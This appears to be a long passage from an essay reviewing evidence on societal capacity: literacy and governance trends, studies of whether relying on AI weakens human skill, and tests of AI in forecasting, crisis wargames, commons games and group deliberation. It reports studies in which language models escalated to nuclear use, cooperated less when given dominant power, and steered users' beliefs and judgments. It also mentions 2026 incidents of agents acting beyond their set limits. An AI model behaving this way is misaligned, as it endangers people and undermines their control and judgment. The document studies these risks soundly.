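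NBC Philadelphia reported that skills fell in most of the other participating countries between 2017 and 2023, so the US stayed about level with them. This could reflect a real decline across rich countries, perhaps caused partly by the pandemic, but the test may also have become harder when every country switched to the same tablets.

Not everyone the interviewers approached took part. NCES aimed for 6,020 respondents, including some aged 66 to 74, but only 4,637 completed the questionnaire, despite a $100 payment for finishing the assessment. Statisticians can give more weight to groups that responded less, such as people with little schooling. But they can't correct for a change over time in how often the better readers within a group refuse.

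The 2023 survey also added a brief interview for people who could not answer the main questionnaire because of a language barrier, but this change explains little of the nine-point rise. These people made up 0.9% of the US sample, according to the OECD's *The methodology of the 2023 Survey of Adult Skills*. Even if all of them counted as low scorers, they would account for less than one point of the rise.

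I would normally read this kind of evidence cautiously, but a nine-point rise is large, and no known change in the sample is big enough to produce it.

 The effect of the new test is harder to rule out, so the rise is probably partly real, but its true size is uncertain.

### Falling progress in American schools

Schools test almost every pupil, so their results don't depend on who volunteers. The Education Scorecard, a project by researchers at Harvard, Stanford and Dartmouth, puts different states' test results on a common scale to compare school districts across the US. In the May 2026 edition, Dewey and colleagues describe a "learning recession" that began years before the pandemic, which then made it worse. The mix of pupils can still change as families move or leave public schools, but usually slowly.

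Thomas Kane of Harvard dates the start of the decline to about a decade ago, after policymakers "switched off the early warning system of test-based accountability". Between 2012 and 2015 the federal government loosened and then replaced a law that had penalised schools for low scores. If Kane is right, schools became less able to notice and correct errors, the kind of institutional decline the models of gradual disempowerment describe. But smartphones also spread among teenagers in those years, so the timing alone can't separate the two possible causes.

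Recent schooling can't explain much of the fall in adult literacy. About a quarter of the low scorers in 2023 were aged 55 to 65, about the same share as in 2012. Most of these older adults had left school by the late 1980s. Either adults lost skills after leaving school, or the new test was harder for people of all ages.

### Whether governments are getting worse

Researchers often measure the quality of government by asking experts to rate it. Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project based at the University of Gothenburg, asks several experts on each country about press freedom, independent courts, fair elections and similar matters, then uses a statistical model to adjust for experts who rate more harshly than others. V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2025* estimated that the level of democracy enjoyed by the average person in the world had fallen back to where it was in 1985, or to its 1996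 level if every country is counted equally. Decline in a few very populous countries, especially India, accounts for much of the difference.

In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Andrew Little and Anne Meng looked at facts that require less judgment, such as how often ruling parties lose elections and whether leaders respect term limits. They found little sign of a global decline in democracy over the previous decade and suggested that experts might have become more pessimistic. Knutsen and colleagues, who work on V-Dem, replied in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024) that these facts cover too little of what democracy involves, and that choosing which facts to count also takes judgment.

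Both sides have a point. A government can harass journalists and weaken the courts while holding every election on time, and Little and Meng's measures would mostly not detect it. But if experts everywhere became more pessimistic at the same time, comparing their ratings would not easily reveal the shift. The evidence of decline is stronger for particular countries, where people can check the ratings against known events, than for the world as a whole.

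A less democratic government also isn't necessarily less competent. The World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators come closer to measuring competence. One of them, government effectiveness, combines many surveys and expert ratings of public services, the civil service and policymaking. For most of the indicators' history, however, the compilers set the world average to zero every year, as Kaufmann, Kraay and Mastruzzi explain in *The Worldwide Governance Indicators* (2010). Scores on that scale show how countries compare with each other, but they can't show whether governments in general are losing capacity, because no score would change if every government became worse by the same amount.

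In the OECD's 2023 trust survey, which covered 30 countries, 39% of people had high or moderately high trust in their national government and 44% had little or none. Kelly (2025), in *Political distrust and preferences for regime type*, describes trust in politicians and political institutions as low and falling in many long-standing democracies. People seem to have lost faith mainly in those who make decisions, rather than those who carry them out. Valgarðsson and colleagues, whom Kelly cites, found in *A Crisis of Political Trust?* that trust had generally declined in parliaments and governments but not in the police or civil service.

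Kelly argues that distrust of government can cause bad government as well as result from it. People who distrust the authorities are less likely to vote, obey the law or follow health rules in a pandemic, which makes it harder for the government to get anything done. Most of the evidence for this is correlational. Kelly himself studied how distrust affects support for democracy. He combined surveys over time with an experiment on about 5,000 Americans, and concluded that distrust makes people less supportive of democracy and more open to authoritarian rule. The evidence is mixed on whether distrust makes people want experts to govern.

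### Whose preferences policy follows

In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page tested how far US policy follows the preferences of ordinary citizens. They compared the outcomes of 1,779 proposed policy changes from 1981 to 2002 with the preferences of middle-income Americans, high-income Americans and organised interest groups. Once they accounted for the preferences of the other two groups, those of middle-income Americans had almost no effect on the outcome. Middle-income Americans often got the policies they wanted, but mostly when high-income Americans wanted them too.

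Critics replied that the rich and the middle class agree so often that it's hard to tell whose preferences influenced policy. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017), in *When Do the Rich Win?*, found that majorities of the two groups agreed on about 90% of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time, a lead that chance could easily produce in so few cases. Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, used simulations to argue that Gilens and Page's method can greatly understate the influence of the middle class, though Gilens disputed how the simulations were set up.

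The criticisms weaken the claim that ordinary Americans have no influence, but they don't show that everyone has equal influence. The original study treats two decades as a single period, so it can't show that responsiveness declined. Gilens and Page did find a strong bias towards the status quo, even when large majorities wanted change. This bias matters for global problems because solving them usually requires changing policy.

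### Three attempts at global cooperation

In 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Countries have since eliminated about 99% of the chemicals it controls. The *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022), written by scientists for the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, projects that the layer will recover to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

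Climate policy has achieved less. Governments signed a framework treaty in 1992 and adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, yet global greenhouse gas emissions reached a record in 2024, according to UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025*. The report projects about 2.8°C of warming this century under current policies, down from the 3 to 3.5°C projected at the time of the Paris Agreement. This is progress, but still far short of the agreement's goal of keeping warming well below 2°C.

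Governments are unlikely to have lost much ability to cooperate in the five years between the Montreal Protocol on ozone and the first climate treaty. The problems were different, because a small number of companies made most of the ozone-destroying chemicals and could develop substitutes, whereas almost every part of the economy burned fossil fuels. The Montreal Protocol also still worked on a similar kind of problem nearly thirty years later, when governments agreed in Kigali in 2016 to extend it to a group of powerful greenhouse gases used in cooling. The gap $G(t)$ for climate change therefore seems to come mainly from high demands rather than falling capacity.

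The pandemic agreement is harder to classify. Members of the WHO adopted it in May 2025 after more than three years of talks, with 124 countries in favour, none against and 11 abstaining. They left one of the hardest parts for a later annex, which was to set the terms on which countries share samples of dangerous pathogens and receive vaccines and treatments in return. Countries that supply samples want a guaranteed share of the vaccines, and countries with large drug companies are reluctant to promise it. As with the Colorado River, much of the difficulty is over who gives something up. But the WHO also became weaker when it lost its largest funder, the US, which had announced its withdrawal in January 2025.

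These are three well-known cases, so they can't establish a trend. They do show that a government's failure to solve a problem is poor evidence that governments have become less capable, unless they used to solve similarly hard problems.

### From test scores to policy

The measures of decline don't move together, even within one country. Wahlkrantz and Melin note that Finnish conscripts' test scores fell after 1997, yet Finland had the highest average literacy score of any country in the 2023 adult skills survey. Much of the evidence for falling IQ comes from the Nordic countries, which also rank near the top of the World Bank's ratings for government effectiveness. Anyone building a single index of collective problem-solving would have to decide how much weight to give adult literacy relative to institutional measures such as judicial independence.

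A fall in average scores could reduce the number of good candidates for public office, make officials reason less well, or make it harder for voters to judge what a government has done. Each effect needs its own evidence, because organisations select and train their staff, and laws and procedures can compensate for some individual mistakes. Policy could also affect scores, since governments decide how to run the schools.

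Institutional capacity can change much faster than any of these scores. Danish conscripts' scores fell by about two points across twenty years of birth cohorts, while the CDC lost over a quarter of its staff in fourteen months.

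## Studies of whether relying on AI weakens judgment

The feedback loop between weak institutions and AI depends on delegation making people less capable. That could happen through deskilling, through automation bias, or because people never learn the skill in the first place. For example, a recruit who joins the imaginary health ministry after it adopts the AI system may never learn to make forecasts.

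Some effects of relying on AI are easier to reverse than others. An epidemiologist who trusts an AI system too much but has kept her skills can still do the work once someone switches it off. If she is out of practice, she may need weeks or months to recover. A recruit who never learned the work needs someone to teach her, and if her ministry has hired people like her for thirty years, it may have no teachers left.

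### Learning with a chatbot

The best evidence is about learners. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested two chatbots on pupils studying maths at a Turkish high school. The randomised trial involved nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes over four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some pupils practised with a chatbot built on GPT-4 that answered whatever they asked, others used a version that gave hints but withheld the answer, and the rest had no AI. Everyone then took a test without AI.

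KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that pupils with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those without AI but scored 17% lower on the test. A pupil who would have scored 60 by practising alone would have scored about 50. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, suggests that pupils used the chatbot as a "crutch". Knowledge at Wharton reports that those who used AI were too optimistic about their learning. A ministry recruit with the same illusion would have no reason to change how she worked.

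The trial covered one subject at one school, so it can't show whether the gap would last or whether pupils would learn to use the chatbot better. The pupils learned less than they could have, but the trial doesn't show that any of them lost an ability.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found a similar effect in adults. They recruited 52 programmers, almost all with at least four years of experience, and gave them up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a programming library that none of them had used. A randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. On a 27-point quiz taken afterwards without AI, that half scored 4.15 points lower than the others, about three-quarters of a standard deviation ($d = 0.738$), which is large for such a brief exercise. The AI group wasn't significantly faster at the tasks either, partly because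 some of them spent so long writing questions to the assistant.

The gap was widest on debugging, or finding and diagnosing errors in code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors and fixed them on their own, so they had more practice. This is the most worrying detail for anyone who expects people to supervise AI, because a supervisor's main job is to find errors. Tamkin works at Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools, and Shen did the research on a fellowship there, so neither had an obvious commercial reason to find harm.

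Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the AI group and sorted most of them by how they used the assistant.

| How they used the assistant | Programmers | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
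| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and because the programmers chose their own approach, the better ones may simply have asked better questions. The averages imply that the programmers without AI scored about 66%, so most of those who used the assistant thoughtfully learned about as much as those without it.

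In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the people told to work without AI used it anyway. Stricter warnings in the second pilot reduced this only to about 25%. A ministry that requires its staff to do some work unaided, as Park and colleagues recommend based on their model, should expect some of them to use AI anyway.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) offers similar evidence. Participants solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI available on request, then alone again. They asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse in the final round. Some of that difference may arise because people who find puzzles hard have more reason to seek help. FutureEd cites a working paper from June 2026, *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, as further evidence that students skip the mental work that leads to learning, but notes that it has not yet been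 peer reviewed.

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues, got far more public attention than any of these studies but is weaker evidence. They measured electrical activity in the brains of 54 people who wrote short essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools. Activity in different brain regions was least connected in the ChatGPT group, and many people in that group struggled to quote from the essay they had just written. Critics objected to the small sample. Only 18 people returned for the session in which participants switched conditions, so the evidence for any lasting effect comes from a handful of people in each condition. People also probably think less while a machine writes for them, so the weaker connectivity during the task is a sign of less effort rather than damaged ability.

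### Help that leaves the thinking to people

The hint-giving chatbot in the Turkish trial prevented the harm but didn't improve test scores. Pupils who used it solved 127% more practice problems than those without AI and scored about the same on the test.

Other studies have found gains. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (2024), an experiment with 274 people, those who received maths help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, against 1.85% for those who received no help. This comparison favours AI, since almost any decent explanation should beat none. The difference between ChatGPT's help and human tutors' help was not statistically significant. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* (2026) describes a mentoring scheme for disadvantaged students in which the AI asked about strategy and was barred from supplying answers. It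 concludes that AI can support students' ability to manage their own learning under those rules.

Withholding the answer may not always be necessary. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with software that points out growths in the bowel later did better on their own than doctors who had trained without it. Perhaps they learned what to look for by being shown growths they would have missed. But the study looked back at the records of only six doctors, who may have differed in other ways.

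All this gives some support to Battu's suggestion that institutions should choose AI that makes its users think. But people can usually get a quicker answer elsewhere. A pupil tired of hints can open another chatbot, and so can a ministry official with sixty regional orders to check.

### Doctors who already had the skill

Most research on whether using AI weakens people's skills concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera and removes growths called polyps. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the share of examinations in which she finds at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can become cancerous. Hospitals now use software that marks possible polyps on the screen, which raises the question of how well doctors search without it.

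Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced this software. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without it in the three months after. The 95% confidence interval for this fall of 6 percentage points runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points. Sánchez (2026) reviews these results in *Augmentation or erosion?*.

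The fall is large, but the study was not randomised. If doctors tended to switch the software on for patients who seemed more likely to have adenomas, the patients examined without it would have had fewer to find. Sánchez treats the result as an early signal and says it can't show whether the loss lasts.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian trial, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of AI software. It recorded the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a rougher measure than adenoma detection. The six experienced doctors' rate was 28.3% before they had the software and 27.2% after they stopped using it. The seven less experienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software and was 36.3% afterwards. Neither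 group's rate after the software differed significantly from its rate before.

These results conflict less than they seem to. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other patients when they did their unaided examinations, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling might fade once doctors go back to searching for themselves. In the Norwegian trial, experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp after they stopped using the software were 0.93 times their odds before they started (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). That is hard to reconcile with a lasting decline as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69, but a smaller decline is possible. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase, so their results are weak evidence.

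Doctors also improve with experience, which can hide a loss of skill from relying on AI. Pedersen and colleagues raise this problem about their own trial and about a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without the software did not decline.

The evidence that skilled people lose their skills is mixed, and much weaker than the evidence that learners fail to acquire them. If skilled people do regain lost skills quickly, the ministry's veterans are less of a concern than its recruits, at least until the veterans retire.

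### Accepting bad advice

Automation bias is easier to produce in an experiment. Dratsch and colleagues, whose study Sánchez also reviews, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposedly new AI product, which the researchers had simulated. They made the first ten suggestions correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

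Experience helped, but even the best group got most of those cases wrong. The effect would probably differ in size in a hospital, where the software makes fewer mistakes and a patient's health is at stake. But fewer mistakes might not make radiologists more careful, since those who almost never see an error have little reason to look for one.

A missing warning can also mislead people. In another experiment, ten British breast-screening specialists read 60 examinations with and without AI. For cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% without AI and 39% with it. An official who relies on an AI system to flag outbreaks could similarly overlook one that it misses.

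Human advisers can mislead people in the same ways. When researchers gave doctors the same wrong advice and attributed it either to an AI or to a human expert, the doctors' accuracy suffered about equally. The ministry's officials might therefore trust a consultant's mistakes as readily as an AI system's. The important difference is that a single faulty system could mislead dozens of ministries, while a consultant usually advises one at a time.

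Training may not be enough to protect people's judgment when they rely on AI. In the one randomised trial that Sánchez found, all 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received AI suggestions with deliberate errors in three of six cases still reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered suggestions. The course may have helped somewhat, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

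### What people hand over in ordinary conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied what people ask of a chatbot in everyday life, rather than how they perform tasks set by experimenters. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and two of their co-authors also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

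They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically her own, or her actions go against her values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might persuade her that the forest is only scrubland, pressure her into ranking economic needs above wildlife when that isn't her own judgment, or draft a public comment that misstates her position.

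This definition concerns outcomes, not abilities. The woman in the example could still have written her own comment. Sharma and colleagues also point out that someone who has GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars has lost a skill but is no less in charge of her life. Their study therefore shows how often people let a chatbot judge for them, which is one way they might lose practice at judging, but it can't show deskilling.

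A conversation rarely reveals what a person truly values, so the researchers mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A more capable Claude model rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on separate scales for beliefs, value judgments and actions. The rating was severe for beliefs if the chatbot confirmed a delusion or made up information, for value judgments if the user systematically left moral questions to the chatbot, and for actions if the user handed it many decisions in different parts of their life.

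Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Sharma and colleagues point out that this would still come to 76,000 a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations. Moderate or severe cases appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development.

They also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, a user seemed to have adopted a false belief and, in some cases, acted on it. In 0.018%, a user had acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message Claude had drafted, and immediately regretted it. These figures are probably too low, because most people who regret taking a chatbot's advice don't return to the conversation to say so.

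The reported rate of severe cases could instead be too high. Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so Claude could still have confused moderate cases with severe ones. Because severe cases are so rare, even a small share of errors could greatly inflate the rate. If Claude wrongly marked one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors alone would produce a rate of 0.05%, about two-thirds of the reported figure.

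In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was much smaller when users had acted against their values, but still above average when they had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. A company that trained its chatbot purely on such ratings could end up rewarding it for taking over people's judgment. The researchers also tested a model that Anthropic had trained to score responses for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and found that its scores did little to encourage or discourage responses that could disempower users.

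Moderate and severe cases became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say why. People may have come to trust chatbots more, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

### From months to decades

The claim about AI and human capacity concerns institutions over decades, but most of this evidence follows individuals for an hour to a few months. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why the larger claim is hard to test. Experiments can measure whether people learn, but not across a whole society. Companies' records of AI use cover huge numbers of people, but they show how people use their existing skills, not whether they are building new ones. The paper does not claim that current evidence proves AI is eroding learning at scale.

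*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), the longest study of individuals, suggests that the effect varies between people. It uses the practice records of 10,419 people on Codeforces, a website for competitive programmers, from 2018 to 2025. A practice style that the paper associates with AI was correlated with slower improvement among users with no link to the elite international contests, but not among users with such a link. The paper's explanation is that contests that ban AI select people who use it to practise more effectively and exclude those who let it practise for them. Testing job applicants without AI is an inexpensive step the ministry could take in response, though the finding is only a correlation.

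The results of short studies can't simply be extrapolated to longer periods. If the Polish doctors' unaided detection rate kept falling by a fifth every three months, it would be down by about 60% after a year, and nobody has observed a decline like that. Effects could grow more slowly, level off or reverse. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* (2026), which pools many studies, found no significant difference in effects between shorter and longer studies, but even a long university course is brief compared with a career. None of this research provides the annual rate of loss required for Sahoo's model.

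Institutions can also maintain or lose capacity in ways that individuals can't. A hospital can schedule regular examinations without the software, which might keep its doctors in practice. If it cuts training, it can lose capacity as people retire, even if no doctor becomes less skilled. A study that followed individual doctors would miss that loss.

A better test would follow agencies that adopted AI at different times and, every few years, have their staff handle an unfamiliar problem without it. Such a study would take years. GPT-4, the model behind the Turkish pupils' chatbots, came out in 2023, so no agency has yet used a chatbot that capable for even five years.

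## Tests of AI deciding and of AI helping people decide

Experiments can directly test two premises of the necessity argument. The first is that AI decides better than people on collective problems, which researchers can test by comparing AI with people. The second is that *assistive use* would not be good enough. Testing that requires comparing AI deciding alone with people who have the same AI to help them, which researchers have done much less often.

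### Forecasting is not choosing

AI has come furthest in forecasting. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026), which runs forecasting tournaments, reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI and projected that AI could overtake them by mid-2027. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute suggested that AI was level with *superforecasters*, people with exceptional forecasting records, on the institute's own changing set of questions. On 5 September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

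Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting firm Preseen, describes AI's tournament wins as more like "exhibition results" than strict head-to-head tests. He attributes AI's advantage mainly to speed. An AI can do research in half an hour that would take him a week, and for one question Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. He also says that top human forecasters already use AI, so some of the people who lost may have had AI help. If their AI was as good as the winner's, their losses would be evidence against assistive use, but the tournament didn't control for that.

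The imaginary health ministry could use forecasts this good. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that one firm, Mantic, has already worked for the British government. But forecasters in a tournament predict whether something will happen, and their answers don't affect it. The minister needs to know what would happen if she closed schools and what would happen if she didn't, and she will see only one of those outcomes.

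AI is weaker, or at least less tested, on conditional questions ("if this happens, how likely is that?"). Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tried such questions about a year earlier, AI did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Researchers at the institute told the blog's author that they thought AI was still behind the best human forecasters on them.

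Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose half of all outbreaks are severe, and regions close schools in 80% of severe outbreaks and 20% of mild ones. The table gives made-up probabilities of hospitals running out of beds.

| | Schools open | Schools closed |
|---|---|---|
| Severe outbreak | 60% | 40% |
| Mild outbreak | 10% | 5% |
| All outbreaks | 20% | 33% |

Closing schools helps in both kinds of outbreak. But regions mostly close schools when an outbreak is already bad, so a forecaster who knew only that a region had closed its schools would correctly predict a worse outbreak there. A minister who took that forecast as advice would leave schools open and make the outbreak worse.

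An AI could reduce this problem by working through hundreds of combinations of other factors, more than any human team would have the patience to try. Astral Codex Ten says at least one company does something similar, though no study shows how well it works. The institute is investigating with Freeciv, a computer strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

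Long-range forecasts are even harder to check because the results may not be known for fifty years. Both human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, so they may do badly when the past is a poor guide. A minister would also have to think of the options and decide how much each outcome matters, which forecasting tournaments don't require.

### Simulated crises

Researchers use simulations to test how AI handles international crises, because it would be irresponsible to hand it a real one. In an early example, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), language models ran eight imaginary nations for 14 turns. The study tested five models in three starting situations, one of which involved no conflict. All five models escalated in some form, often without warning, and in rare cases the nations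 used nuclear weapons. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, are long out of date.

Newer models also escalate. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three of them play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. For each model, the table shows the share of its games in which it reached each of three levels of escalation.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
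|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column makes GPT-5.2 look worse than it was. The game occasionally replaced a player's move with a more aggressive one to imitate accidents, and these replacements caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars. Gemini chose its one all-out war. The models could also make concessions or surrender, but none did in 21 games, even when losing badly.

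GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a time limit and in every game with one. Anyone who had tested it only without a time limit would have concluded that it was cautious, perhaps too cautious. This is a problem for the ministry, which would have to test its system in ordinary weeks and then depend on it in an emergency.

Still, these were only 21 games, each with a winner and no actual deaths. Payne judged the results against history rather than against people playing the same game.

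Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, collected far more data by asking models single questions instead of running games. Experts wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, and eight models answered each version five times, for 380,560 responses. In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use between 8% and 23% of the time. These rates are much lower than Payne's, but the two aren't directly comparable, because Payne counted whether a model used nuclear weapons at any point in a game, and his games averaged about 16 turns. A model with a 10% chance of using them on each turn would do so at least once in about 81% of 16-turn games.

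The inconsistency is more troubling for anyone who wants AI to decide. All five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43% of the time. Jensen and colleagues shuffled the order of the options for each run and used a setting that allows some randomness. A ministry could reduce the randomness, which would make the answers more predictable but wouldn't improve them. Some models also gave a larger share of nuclear answers when the prompt included sentences that described a threat to the country's survival and raised the possibility of a nuclear strike. The scenarios have no correct answers, so nobody can say which responses were right.

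Few studies compare AI decisions with people's. Payne cites a study by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the US and China. Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, gave six newer models the same briefings and options that groups of students had received in four crisis exercises at US universities. The models chose the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round, and 16% to 33% in the second. Each decision had three to six options, so random choices would have matched the students' about 17% to 33% of the time, roughly the same as the models' rate in the second round. The models decided differently from the students, but not necessarily worse, since the students could have been wrong.

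### Sharing a resource

Fisheries and the climate pose a different kind of problem, in which each party gains by taking more but everyone loses if they all do. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) tested eleven AI models on a simple version. Four copies of a model share a pool of money for 12 rounds, and whatever they leave doubles each round, up to a limit. If together they take no more than half each round, the pool never runs out.

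With four equal agents, five of the six models in the main results kept the pool going in all five runs. Borah then made one agent a "king", who moved last and could take everything left. With a king, only GPT-4o succeeded every time, and GPT-5 went from five successes to none. Across all eleven models, adding a dominant agent reduced the survival rate by up to 87.3%.

Power can also change the outcome when people play, as Cox, Ostrom and Walker found in the 2011 experiment that Borah adapted. This matters because a handover would give an AI this kind of power. An AI that cooperates well as one of several equals may behave quite differently when nobody can stop it, so a good record among equals is weak evidence of how it would use that power.

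Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, tested whether AI agents manage a shared fishery better when they can make laws. Five agents wrote rules as short computer programs, tested them and voted on them. Each of eight models played each version of the game five times. When there were enough fish for everyone, the group lasted 12 rounds without anyone starving in 52.5% of runs without laws and 75% of runs with them. This difference could be due to chance, because it was no longer statistically significant after a correction for making several comparisons. When the fishery couldn't feed all five agents, laws raised the share only from 0% to 2.5%.

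The agents in those hopeless fisheries often proposed removing a member so that the rest could survive, then voted the proposal down. When Rehm put one such law to them in a new vote, 8% supported it if the preview named the agent who would go, and 55% if the removal would happen later. Making one agent a dictator who could pass laws alone raised the success rate to 15%, not a significant improvement. Giving the group savings at the start raised it to 27.5%, mostly without anyone having to leave. More resources therefore seemed to help more than a more decisive ruler, and the same might be true for a ministry short of epidemiologists.

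Davidson suggested that everyone could have an AI to represent their interests. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated something close to that in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. Three models wrote strategies for three games about shared problems, some for users who wanted a selfish assistant and some for users who wanted a public-spirited one. Simulated users then copied whoever was earning more. In groups of four, the users' final results were between 57% and 91% of the way from the worst possible to the best, depending on the game. In groups of 64, selfish assistants came to dominate and that figure fell to between 4% and 23%, even though each assistant was still doing roughly what its user asked.

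The assistants in that simulation couldn't talk to one another, make agreements or build reputations, which are the usual ways out of such traps. Real representatives would have at least some of these options. But the result means that giving everyone a loyal AI isn't enough without institutions that reward cooperation, and the argument that AI is necessary starts from the premise that institutions are weak.

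Outside simulations, AI companies disclosed several incidents in 2026 in which their agents acted well beyond the limits that people had set for them.

These tests show that AI's success at forecasting doesn't automatically carry over to collective decisions. They don't show that people would do better. People have emptied real fisheries, and the simulated epidemics earlier in this debate didn't include human officials either.

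### Helping groups agree

AI can help people decide by supplying information, and it can also try to find common ground among them. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) describes a system that does this, the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafts several group statements, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system uses those predictions to choose one statement, the members criticise it, and the system revises it.

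The experiments involved 5,734 people. When participants compared the system's statements with a human mediator's, they preferred the system's 56% of the time. Their views also tended to move closer together after the discussion. The human mediators were fellow participants rather than professionals, so a skilled mediator might have beaten the system. Agreement was also easier to reach than it would be on a budget, because nobody had to live with the result.

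Collective dialogues work with larger groups. Participants answer open questions online and vote on one another's answers, and software looks for positions that have support on every side. In 2025, Konya and colleagues reported on a 2024 project with about 138 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, held during the war in Gaza. The project used language models to help draft joint statements, which at least 84% of participants on each side supported. The setting was far harder than a laboratory, but everyone involved already worked for peace, so the project couldn't show whether the two populations would agree.

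Another use is to help people accept a decision they dislike. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 181 people on topics such as the minimum wage. An AI interviewer asked some of them about their lives and opinions. Some then explored a chart that showed each interviewee's predicted level of support and let them listen to clips of other people's experiences. All the participants saw decisions that went against their preferences. Those who had used the chart considered the decisions more legitimate and trusted the process more, though they weren't consistently more willing to engage with people who disagreed with them.

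This is encouraging for anyone who wants citizens to keep taking part. But a tool that makes people more willing to accept decisions could also make them more willing to accept bad ones. Fulay and colleagues measured how people felt about the process, not whether the policies were wise.

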